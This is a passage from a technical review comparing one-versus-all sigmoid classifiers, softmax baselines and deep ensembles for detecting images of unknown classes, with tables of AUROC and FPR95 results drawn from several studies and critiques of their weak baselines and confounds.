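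In the wide sense, an ensemble is any system that combines several models. The narrow sense, which matters for the disagreement formula, requires repeated estimates of the same quantity. K binary classifiers can be called an ensemble in the wide sense only, so differences between their outputs do not mean what disagreement means in a deep ensemble.

OVNNI, which multiplies each binary network's output by the matching softmax probability, is a less clear case. Without class weights in the loss, both numbers estimate the probability that a known image belongs to the class. Comparing the two estimates could show whether they agree, but multiplying them hides this. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a product of 0.25, and so do scores of 0.976 and 0.256. The difference between the estimates might itself be a useful measure, although the class weights that Franchi and colleagues use would shift one of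 them.

### Does more data remove the uncertainty?

If disagreement between models measures epistemic uncertainty, it should shrink as the training data grow. Jain and Bates (2025) prove in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that it does under idealised conditions. When the models are drawn from the range that the data leave plausible, their disagreement falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

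Suppose n training leaves have the same kind of early lesion, and half of them turn out to have scab. The best scab output for such a leaf is 0.5, however large n is, because there is real ambiguity in the photographs. But the standard error of that estimate falls from 0.05 with 100 leaves to 0.016 with 1,000. In this simple case, Jain and Bates's formula reduces to 1/(2n), so the disagreement falls from 0.005 to 0.0005.

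More leaf images would not raise the flower's low scores either. If anything, the scores should fall as the network gets better at recognising each disease. A low OVA score therefore fails the test for both images, because the leaf's ambiguity is permanent and the flower's low score is correct.

Franchi and colleagues list four properties that a measure of confidence should have, including that confidence rises with additional training samples. None of the five experiments in their preprint varies the amount of training data, so they leave this property untested.

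A rejection can still reveal missing knowledge in a looser sense. If someone labelled many flowers and added them as a new class, the retrained system would recognise the flower with high confidence. Padhy and colleagues use "epistemic uncertainty" in roughly this sense, to mean the model's lack of knowledge about data. But this removes the uncertainty by adding a new classifier to the K existing ones, not by making the existing classifiers' predictions more precise.

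Deep ensembles do not measure all epistemic uncertainty either. Jain and Bates trained networks on many reweighted versions of each dataset, with several random starts per version, to separate the effect of the data from that of the random start. A deep ensemble trains every network on the same data, so it captures only the effect of the random start.

| Dataset | Effect of the data, relative to the effect of the random start |
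|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.11 |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 0.30 |
| AG News, 120,000 articles | 0.37 |
| ISIC skin lesions, 900 images | 0.66 |

On the skin images, a deep ensemble would miss roughly 40% of the total. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) raises the same objection that this kind of epistemic uncertainty reflects only disagreement caused by random starts. The proof also assumes that the chosen model class can represent the true probabilities, which Jain and Bates admit is doubtful for deep networks. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reasonably calls disagreement a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

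### Averaging several OVA networks

One can combine OVA classification with ensembling by training several complete OVA networks from different random starts and averaging their outputs for each class. The system then uses the averages to label or reject the input, as it would use the outputs of a single OVA network. If all the networks give low outputs for every class, the averages are low too, so the system can still reject the input as belonging to none of the classes.

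Each class also gets its own measure of disagreement:

D_k = h(q̄_k) − (1/M) Σ h(q_mk), where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

The sum now adds different networks' outputs for the same yes-or-no question. The invented example below gives three networks' scab outputs for four images. For each image, no other class has a higher average output than scab.

| Image | Scab outputs | Average | Disagreement |
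|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scab leaf | 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Flower | 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Early lesion, scab or rust | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Unfamiliar leaf | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.330 |

With a threshold of 0.6 on the average score, the system rejects every image except the clear scab leaf. The networks all give the flower a low score for scab and the early lesion a score near 0.5, but their scores for the unfamiliar leaf differ. A single OVA network could not distinguish the early lesion from the unfamiliar leaf if it scored both 0.50, and a softmax ensemble could not give the flower low scores for every class.

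Sale and colleagues developed these per-class measures and note that they correspond directly to splitting a task into one-versus-rest problems. In one of their examples, an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty about a cancer patient's scan was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so a doctor labelling more scans could concentrate on those two classes. *VI-PANN* (2024) applies the same decomposition to sound recordings, using K independent sigmoid outputs, and sums the uncertainties over the classes. Each of its models is a single network with random weights that can be sampled repeatedly to give several versions of the network, so it is close to an ensemble of OVA networks.

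Variance is an alternative to entropy for measuring disagreement. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out that variance is well defined for a yes-or-no question but not for a choice among several unordered classes. Outputs of 0.01 and 0.09 have the same variance as outputs of 0.46 and 0.54, but the entropy-based disagreement is 0.019 for the first pair and 0.003 for the second. This difference could matter for OVA, where most outputs are close to zero.

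The choice between variance and entropy measures has made little difference in practice so far. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on two image datasets and tested each with two sets of unfamiliar images. The AUROCs of the two measures never differed by more than 0.016. In one test, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.2, a later collection of the same ten classes, was almost 1, which suggests that the networks detected some difference in how the images were prepared.

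An ensemble of five shared-feature OVA networks needs about five times the resources of one. With ResNet-18 networks and ten classes, the ensemble has about 56 million parameters, less than half of OVNNI's 123 million, and adding classes barely increases the resources it needs.

Ensembles of OVA networks do not seem to have been tested directly on unknown classes. Sale and colleagues used ordinary multiclass ensembles, so their results do not show how much an OVA network gains from averaging. Oberdiek and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They got a higher AUROC by averaging an OVA network's predictions with dropout, but they had also trained that network on generated negatives. A proper test would compare an ensemble of five OVA networks with a single OVA network and with an ensemble of five softmax networks trained on the same classes.

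### How well disagreement detects unknown inputs

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unknown images. Detecting unknown images by the networks' disagreement alone gave a mean FPR95 of 78.8%, worse than the 62.1% from a single network's softmax entropy.

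Newer studies have had mixed results. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) tested four vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the unknowns. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) got repeated estimates in a different way, by drawing 500 networks from a learned distribution over weights. They used 5,000 training images and four sets of unknowns for each dataset. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the sets of unknowns where there was more than one.

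| Test | Disagreement | Entropy of the average | Entropy of one ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ImageNet classes (Xia and Bouganis) | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-100, deep ensemble | 0.825 | 0.819 | – |
| MNIST (Raina and Schmah) | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-10 (Raina and Schmah) | 0.687 | 0.912 | 0.905 |

Disagreement beat the entropy of the average in only one of the four tests, by 0.006 in a single run. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a better result for an ensemble of five networks trained on intensive-care records. Disagreement distinguished newborns from the training patients with an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for softmax confidence. However, newborns are an unfamiliar group of patients and not necessarily an unknown class.

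The CIFAR-10 score may be low because the sampled networks were too similar to disagree much. Raina and Schmah started from pretrained weights and used a method that kept the networks close to those weights. On MNIST, the average AUROC of disagreement rose from 0.867 with 500 training images to 0.953 with 5,000. This fits the theory if more data made the networks agree on known digits faster than on other images.

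Xia and Bouganis offer a more general explanation for the poor results. Disagreement is high only when individual networks are confident and contradict each other. Many unknown images make every network unsure, so disagreement stays low. Disagreement did best on images selected because a trained network was confidently wrong about them. Otherwise, they argue that an ensemble helps because its members make different detection errors, and averaging their scores partly cancels these errors. Averaging the energy score over the five networks gave the best results, with a mean FPR95 of 43.4%, compared with 47.7% for the energy score of one network.

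This problem could be worse in an ensemble of OVA networks. As the networks get better at rejecting a flower, their outputs all move closer to zero, so their disagreement would be about as low for a firmly rejected flower as for the clearest scab leaves. The decision to reject an input should therefore be based on the average outputs. Disagreement is more useful as a second check on inputs that would be accepted based on those averages, where it could show that acceptance depends on a few of the networks.

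## How well does the method detect unknown classes in tests?

In Shah's experiments, replacing softmax with sigmoids made a network better at telling apple leaves from images of unknown classes. The AUROC rose from 0.415 to 0.794 when the unknown class was flowers and from 0.482 to 0.751 when it was cars. The softmax and sigmoid networks were both ResNet-18s that started from ImageNet weights and trained on the same leaves, without any images of the unknown classes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the five leaf classes, also rose, from 93.4% to 94.2%.

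Some of Shah's other methods also trained on outlier images, which show none of the known classes.

| Method | Outliers in training | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 1.000 |
| Energy score on the softmax network | no | 93.4% | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 0.996 |
| Five sigmoids | no | 94.2% | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 0.745 |
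| WOODS | in an unlabelled mixture | 91.6% | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 | 0.847 |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 0.847 |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.212 |
| Sixth sigmoid for outliers | yes | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The softmax baseline's AUROC of 0.415 is worse than guessing, and reversing the ranking would give 0.585. Shah's discussion of the results reports a softmax AUROC of 0.58 on flowers, so one of the two calculations may have the ranking backwards. If 0.58 is correct, the sigmoids raised AUROC by 0.21 instead of 0.38, which is still a large gain.

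The training schedule may have contributed to the weak baseline. Shah trained for 25 passes over 8,527 images in batches of 32, or about 6,700 steps, and the learning rate rose for the first 4,000. Both networks used this schedule, but it may have suited one loss better than the other. Shah gives only one result per method, so the effect of a different random start is unknown.

Even with sigmoids, the FPR95 on flowers was 0.745. Under the usual definition of FPR95, a threshold that accepts 95% of the leaves would also accept about three quarters of the flowers.

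Shah describes the energy score as a meaningful improvement over softmax confidence, but it was only 0.034 better on cars and 0.002 better on textures, and it was slightly worse on flowers. Removing the normalisation after training was therefore not enough. The sigmoid network's advantage must come from training with the binary loss, which changes both the features and the logits.

The softmax network's features already contained much of the information needed to detect unknown classes, since the nearest-neighbour distance score on them (0.81 on flowers) did slightly better than the sigmoids. Shah did not apply this score to the sigmoid network, so it is unclear whether that network's features were better. Li, Xiao and Shen found that binary cross-entropy usually makes each class's features more compact and the classes more distinct, which could help detection with any output function.

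### Training with outlier images

Shah used 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O as outliers. Its images were chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. Outlier Exposure keeps the softmax and adds a loss for each outlier, −(1/K) Σ log p_k, which is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/K. With five classes, the minimum is 1.61, and an outlier with a probability of 0.96 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a loss of 3.69.

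Energy fine-tuning adds one penalty for leaves and another for outliers:

max(0, E(leaf) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))²

The leaf's energy should be below m_in and the outlier's above m_out. Shah set these two margins to the median energies of held-out leaves and outliers in the softmax network, so about half of each group starts with a penalty. After fine-tuning, one example leaf had an energy of −9.4 and one flower had an energy of −1.4.

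WOODS requires less information about the outliers because it trains on an unlabelled mixture of leaves and outliers, in roughly equal numbers. It also limits how many labelled leaves the detector may reject. The five sigmoids trained without any outliers did better than WOODS on flowers and nearly as well on cars.

The best detector was a one-versus-all classifier with a sixth sigmoid trained to detect outliers. An extra output with no training images tends to zero for every input, but this one was trained on 1,600 outliers and was nearly perfect. Shah excludes it from the ranking as an approximate upper bound because it requires labelled outliers. The exclusion is hard to justify, since Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers.

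The sixth output's large lead over Outlier Exposure may come from how the two were trained. Shah trained the six-output network from ImageNet weights but applied Outlier Exposure to the already trained softmax network, at a much lower learning rate. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared similar methods, using animals as the known classes and the rest of ImageNet as training outliers. Outlier Exposure, an extra background class and a separate known-or-unknown output on shared features all performed about equally well.

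These results also depend on how different the unknown images are from the known ones. Apple leaves photographed in an orchard have little in common with cars or textures, and a network can learn to recognise that difference from varied outliers. None of Shah's unknown images showed an apple leaf with a disease outside the training set, which would be a much harder test.

### Results on CIFAR from 2020

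Padhy and colleagues compared softmax and sigmoids, each with linear and with distance-based logits. The table gives AUROC. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

| Known | Unknown | Linear, softmax | Linear, OVA | Distance, softmax | Distance, OVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.733 | 0.845 | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.703 | 0.893 | 0.826 | 0.619 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
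| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.642 | 0.670 | 0.674 | 0.597 |

With linear logits, OVA detected unknown classes much better than softmax when CIFAR-10 was the known dataset, but barely better when CIFAR-100 was. Cheng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that OVA training does not improve AUROC, but that is true only of the distance-based version and, roughly, of the CIFAR-100 results.

The CIFAR-10 baseline was again weak. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026) reports that a ResNet-50 with ordinary softmax confidence reached 0.861 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, higher than Padhy and colleagues' sigmoids. Against house numbers it reached 0.882, close to the sigmoids' 0.893. The newer network also had stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the output function. But it shows that the baseline's 0.733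 is far below what softmax can achieve.

Padhy and colleagues' own results also support this. Their softmax network separated the two CIFAR datasets better when trained on the 100 classes (0.800) than when trained on the ten (0.733). Later tests usually show the reverse, because an unknown image is more likely to resemble a known class when there are more of them. The CIFAR-100 baseline looks normal, and OVA barely improves on it. The paper also describes the CIFAR-10 network inconsistently, as a ResNet-20 in the main text and as a much larger Wide ResNet 28-10 in the heading of the results table.

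The CIFAR-10 gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Padhy and colleagues' sigmoids gained 0.112 on CIFAR-100 and 0.190 on house numbers, while Zhan and colleagues' softmax results had standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.032 across five random starts. A more plausible explanation is that the training settings suited one loss better than the other.

Zhan and colleagues also improved detection without separate outputs. They changed the training loss but kept softmax probabilities, which must sum to one. Their loss divides an image's softmax probability for its true class by the sum of the probabilities that all images in the batch get for that class. Becoming more confident about every image therefore doesn't reduce the loss. On house numbers, this raised AUROC from 0.882 to 0.943. The Brier loss, which penalises the squared difference between the softmax outputs and the correct answer, reached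 0.933.

### Better calibration with a lower AUROC

Distance-based OVA had the lowest AUROC in all four of Padhy and colleagues' tests, but they recommend it for its calibration. It had the lowest calibration error on corrupted CIFAR images. On the task of sorting requests into 150 types, its calibration error was 0.052, compared with 0.078 for linear OVA and 0.079 for softmax, although its accuracy was 1.3 points lower than softmax's.

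Both results can be true because the measures differ in how they score known images that a system mislabels. AUROC is higher when a system gives known images more confidence than unknown ones, even if it labels the known images incorrectly. To be well calibrated, a system must give those mislabelled images low confidence. In the invented example below, each system is tested on 100 known images, 80 of which it labels correctly, and 100 unknown images.

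| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 80 correctly labelled known images | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Confidence on the 20 mislabelled known images | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Confidence on the 100 unknown images | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Calibration error on known images | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy on inputs with confidence above 0.5 | 100% | 80% |

System A has better calibration but worse AUROC. Padhy and colleagues' confidence histograms show that distance-based OVA behaves like system A, giving low scores both to unknown images and to known images it misclassifies. They prefer the accuracy measure in the last row, which they calculate at many thresholds, counting every accepted unknown image as an error.

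Which system is better depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person checks every rejected photograph, system A is better, because it makes no mistakes on its own. If each rejection starts a search for a new disease, system B is better, because it causes no false alarms, while system A causes 20.

Separate results for correctly and incorrectly labelled known images would show this difference. System A would have an AUROC of 1 for the correctly labelled images and 0 for the others, while system B would have 1 for both. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports detection this way for 56 differently trained ResNet-50 networks and argues that a good detector should do well on both groups.

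Vaze and colleagues also report the open-set classification rate, a curve of the share of known images that a system accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts. The area under this curve is 0.80 for both systems, because a mislabelled image never counts as a success, however confident the system is.

Calibration on known images is not enough to judge open-set recognition, because a system can be perfectly calibrated on them and still give every unknown image a confidence of 1.

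### Separating the loss from the form of the logit

Cheng and colleagues trained networks with distance-based logits using softmax, the OVA loss or their hybrid loss. They call the learned class centres prototypes. Comparing softmax prototypes with OVA prototypes nearly isolates the effect of the loss. The table gives the average AUROC over six sets of unknown images, including textures, house numbers and several kinds of scene. WRN is Wide ResNet 28-10, the larger network.

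| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.916 | 0.912 | 0.766 | 0.758 |
| Energy score on the softmax network | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| Nearest-neighbour score on the softmax network | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.805 |
| Softmax prototypes, distance score | 0.936 | 0.933 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| OVA prototypes | 0.943 | 0.935 | 0.809 | 0.802 |
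| Hybrid prototypes | 0.947 | 0.939 | 0.815 | 0.805 |

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, OVA prototypes scored 2.7 points higher than ordinary softmax. Softmax prototypes scored 2.0 points higher, so the OVA loss itself added 0.7. On CIFAR-100 it added 1.9 points. With the larger network, it added only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100. Differences this small could be due to chance, and Cheng and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between training runs.

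Cheng and colleagues also report FPR95, which they define as the share of known images that the system rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. The usual definition swaps the roles of known and unknown images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, softmax prototypes had the lowest (best) FPR95 at 33.9%, compared with 36.6% for the hybrid loss and 39.7% for OVA. On CIFAR-100, OVA did better than softmax prototypes, at 72.0% against 75.6%.

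The networks in this comparison also differ in both loss and score. Cheng and colleagues scored the OVA networks by the K + 1 probabilities, but the softmax prototype networks by distance to the nearest prototype. When they scored the softmax prototype networks by probability instead, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.936 to 0.919, barely above an ordinary softmax classifier. Most of the prototypes' advantage over the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 therefore came from measuring distance at test time.

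Nearest-neighbour scoring roughly matched OVA without retraining, though it has to store features from the training images. On CIFAR-100, ASH performed best, reaching 0.830 with the ResNet-18 and 0.852 with the WRN. It modifies the activations of a trained softmax network at test time.

### What better softmax training can achieve

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. Across three methods on small image benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. For networks of different designs trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes were closely related to the known ones and 0.63 when they were more distant. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

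The softmax baseline improved with longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. With 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet known and 180 unknown, AUROC rose from 0.577 in earlier work to 0.827. Replacing softmax confidence with the maximum logit added only 0.003. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown, the new training raised AUROC from 0.677 to 0.901, and the maximum logit raised it further to 0.936.

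Vaze and colleagues gave a leading specialised method most of the training improvements they had used for the maximum-logit baseline, and the two methods then had almost identical average AUROCs over six benchmarks. This is a good reason to distrust any comparison in which the new method was trained more carefully than the baseline.

Differences in accuracy could explain part of Cheng and colleagues' results. With CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18, accuracy was 75.8% for ordinary softmax, 77.0% for softmax prototypes, 78.0% for OVA and 78.6% for the hybrid loss, the same order as their AUROCs. The prototype networks were trained with batches of 64 and the ordinary one with batches of 128, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy. But AUROC did not follow accuracy with the WRN, where the hybrid loss had the lowest accuracy of the three prototype versions and the highest AUROC.

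Accuracy does not explain Shah's results either. The sigmoid network was only 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the softmax one, and energy fine-tuning detected unknown images far better than both despite lower accuracy. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks are better calibrated, so their low confidence is a better sign of a new class. However, calibration concerns known inputs, so it guarantees nothing about unknown ones.

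A more recent comparison also supports ordinary cross-entropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with cross-entropy and three other losses, five times each, and tested them under the standard OpenOOD rules. Prototype loss uses softmax over distances to class centres. Triplet loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Average precision loss rewards the network, for each class, for ranking that class's images above all others. Each table cell gives the AUROC for unknown images similar to the known ones, then for less similar ones.

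| Known data | Cross-entropy | Prototype | Triplet | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.882, 0.910 | 0.879, 0.913 | 0.889, 0.923 | 0.888, 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.809, 0.805 | 0.800, 0.799 | 0.770, 0.805 | 0.793, 0.777 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.835, 0.912 | 0.808, 0.897 | 0.744, 0.847 | 0.825, 0.905 |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent loss, although triplet loss and average precision loss were slightly better on CIFAR-10. Genç and colleagues did not test sigmoids with binary cross-entropy. Of the losses they did test, average precision loss is the closest to one-versus-all, because it treats each class as a separate problem of that class against the rest.

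Genç and colleagues may have missed some of the benefit of average precision loss by scoring these networks with softmax entropy. Adding a constant to all of one image's logits can change that image's rank in every class, and therefore the loss, but it leaves softmax entropy unchanged. They acknowledge that their results compare combinations of loss and score, not losses alone.

### Tests at ImageNet scale

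Few tests have compared OVA with softmax on hundreds of classes. Padhy and colleagues trained sigmoids on ImageNet but tested them only on corrupted images of known classes. Cheng and colleagues used 500 ImageNet classes as known and photographs of textures as unknown. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and, separately, trained new output layers on a frozen vision transformer, DeiT-S.

| Method | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, DeiT-S |
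|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.834 | 0.864 |
| Energy score on the softmax network | 0.880 | 0.856 |
| Softmax prototypes, probability score | 0.838 | 0.876 |
| OVA prototypes | 0.868 | 0.912 |
| Hybrid prototypes | 0.859 | 0.907 |

OVA prototypes outperformed softmax prototypes by 3.0 points with the ResNet-50 and 3.6 with the transformer, a larger lead than on CIFAR. But here the softmax prototypes used the weaker probability score, which may explain some of the lead. With the ResNet-50, the energy score on an ordinary softmax network still outperformed OVA.

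OVA works better than the energy score when a system also has to reject its own mistakes on known images. Cheng and colleagues measured this by accepting known images from most to least confident and averaging the error rate among the accepted images as their number grew. For the ResNet-50, the average was 5.0% with softmax confidence, 5.2% with OVA and 8.4% with energy. On the transformer, OVA alone did much worse than softmax confidence (6.9% against 3.7%), but the hybrid loss reduced the average to 3.4%.

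Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) ran an earlier, independent test in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* They trained networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on 434 kinds of place, and combined each training method with several ways of scoring inputs. Thresholding the OVA network's sigmoid outputs gave an average detection score of 0.764, compared with 0.715 for thresholding softmax confidence. OpenMax, applied to the softmax network, scored higher than both, at 0.804.

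Roady and colleagues conclude that changing the training method did not considerably improve on ordinary cross-entropy features at this scale. ODIN scored best with every training method. It divides the logits by a constant and slightly alters each test image to raise its highest softmax probability, which tends to increase more for known images than for unknown ones.

Their version of OVA may have been at a disadvantage because of how they weighted the loss. The weighting kept the many negative examples of each class from outweighing the few positive ones, which kept accuracy comparable. But, as on smaller datasets, it also weakens the bias toward "no" that helps OVA reject unfamiliar images. They also found that training on background images can help, but that suitable images become extremely hard to find when there are 1,000 known classes to avoid.

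Textures are also an easier test than new classes that resemble the known ones. Vaze and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on 1,000 other ImageNet classes chosen for their similarity to the known ones, and the maximum logit had an AUROC of only 0.728. On 1,000 less similar classes, it reached 0.787.

Medical data can be even harder. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) trained a softmax classifier on brain recordings of four common seizure types and tested how well seven scores detected four rarer types as unknown. The best average AUROC was 0.66. When the study instead left one common type out of training, every score had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.58, only slightly better than guessing. The study did not test OVA, so it is unknown whether OVA would do better on such data.

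The table below collects the main comparisons. The figures are AUROCs, except for Roady and colleagues' average detection scores.

| Source | Known data | Unknown data | Baseline | OVA | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Five apple-leaf classes | Flowers | 0.415 | 0.794 | Baseline worse than guessing, possibly reversed; one result per method |
| Shah | Five apple-leaf classes | Cars | 0.482 | 0.751 | Weak baseline; one result per method |
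| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.733 | 0.845 | Weak baseline; network unclear |
| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.703 | 0.893 | Weak baseline; network unclear |
| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.802 | Difference small enough to be chance |
| Padhy and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.642 | 0.670 | No reported variation between runs |
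| Cheng and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Six image sets | 0.936, softmax prototypes | 0.943 | Different scores; gain nearly disappears in a larger network |
| Cheng and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | Six image sets | 0.790, softmax prototypes | 0.809 | Different scores; OVA network more accurate |
| Cheng and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 500 ImageNet classes | Textures | 0.838, softmax prototypes | 0.868 | Different scores; energy on ordinary softmax reached 0.880 |
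| Roady and colleagues | ImageNet and Places | Several image sets | 0.715 | 0.764 | Weighted OVA loss; OpenMax on softmax reached 0.804 |
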